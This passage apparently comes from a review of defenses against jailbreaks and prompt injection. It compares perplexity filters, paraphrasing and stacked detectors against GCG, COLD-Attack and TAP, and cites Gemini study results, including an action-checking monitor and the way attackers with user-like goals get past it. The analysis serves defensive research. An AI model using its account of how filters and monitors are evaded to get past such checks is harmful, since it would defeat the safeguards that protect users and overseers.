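Paraphrasing only the prompts that the filter flags tends to protect the model about as well as the weaker of the two defenses on each attack. COLD-Attack's readable suffixes mostly pass the filter, so they would reach the model unchanged, even though paraphrasing would have disabled nearly all of them. With GCG, paraphrasing flagged prompts instead of blocking them could let some attacks through. Blocking flagged prompts and paraphrasing all the others tends to protect about as well as the stronger defense, but ordinary users then get both the filter's false refusals and the worse answers that paraphrasing causes.

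Even that version helps only against attacks that fail at least one of the two tests. TAP's text is readable and works through its meaning, so it can pass both. *Logit-Gap Steering* paired a perplexity filter with an output classifier, and this combination had the same limit because the filter added almost nothing against low-perplexity suffixes. Zhan and colleagues expected combinations to give stronger protection but didn't test any. Nasr and colleagues tested several detectors stacked together and report that their attacks still got through.

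The Gemini study had more success with two defenses that work differently. It combined the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 with an instruction, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate in the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The instruction probably accounts for most of that drop, since the same attack succeeded only 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 with the instruction alone. The instruction's drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share their private information with someone they trust.

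The strongest single defense in that study gives a separate model the user's request and the action Gemini is about to take, but not the attacker's text. The model checks whether the action plausibly follows from the request. The best adaptive attack against this defense succeeded 3% of the time. An attacker whose goal resembles the user's could still get past it, for instance by redirecting emails that the user had asked the assistant to forward. The defense also has no counterpart for jailbreaks, because the attacker writes the whole request, leaving no trusted instruction to compare the answer with.
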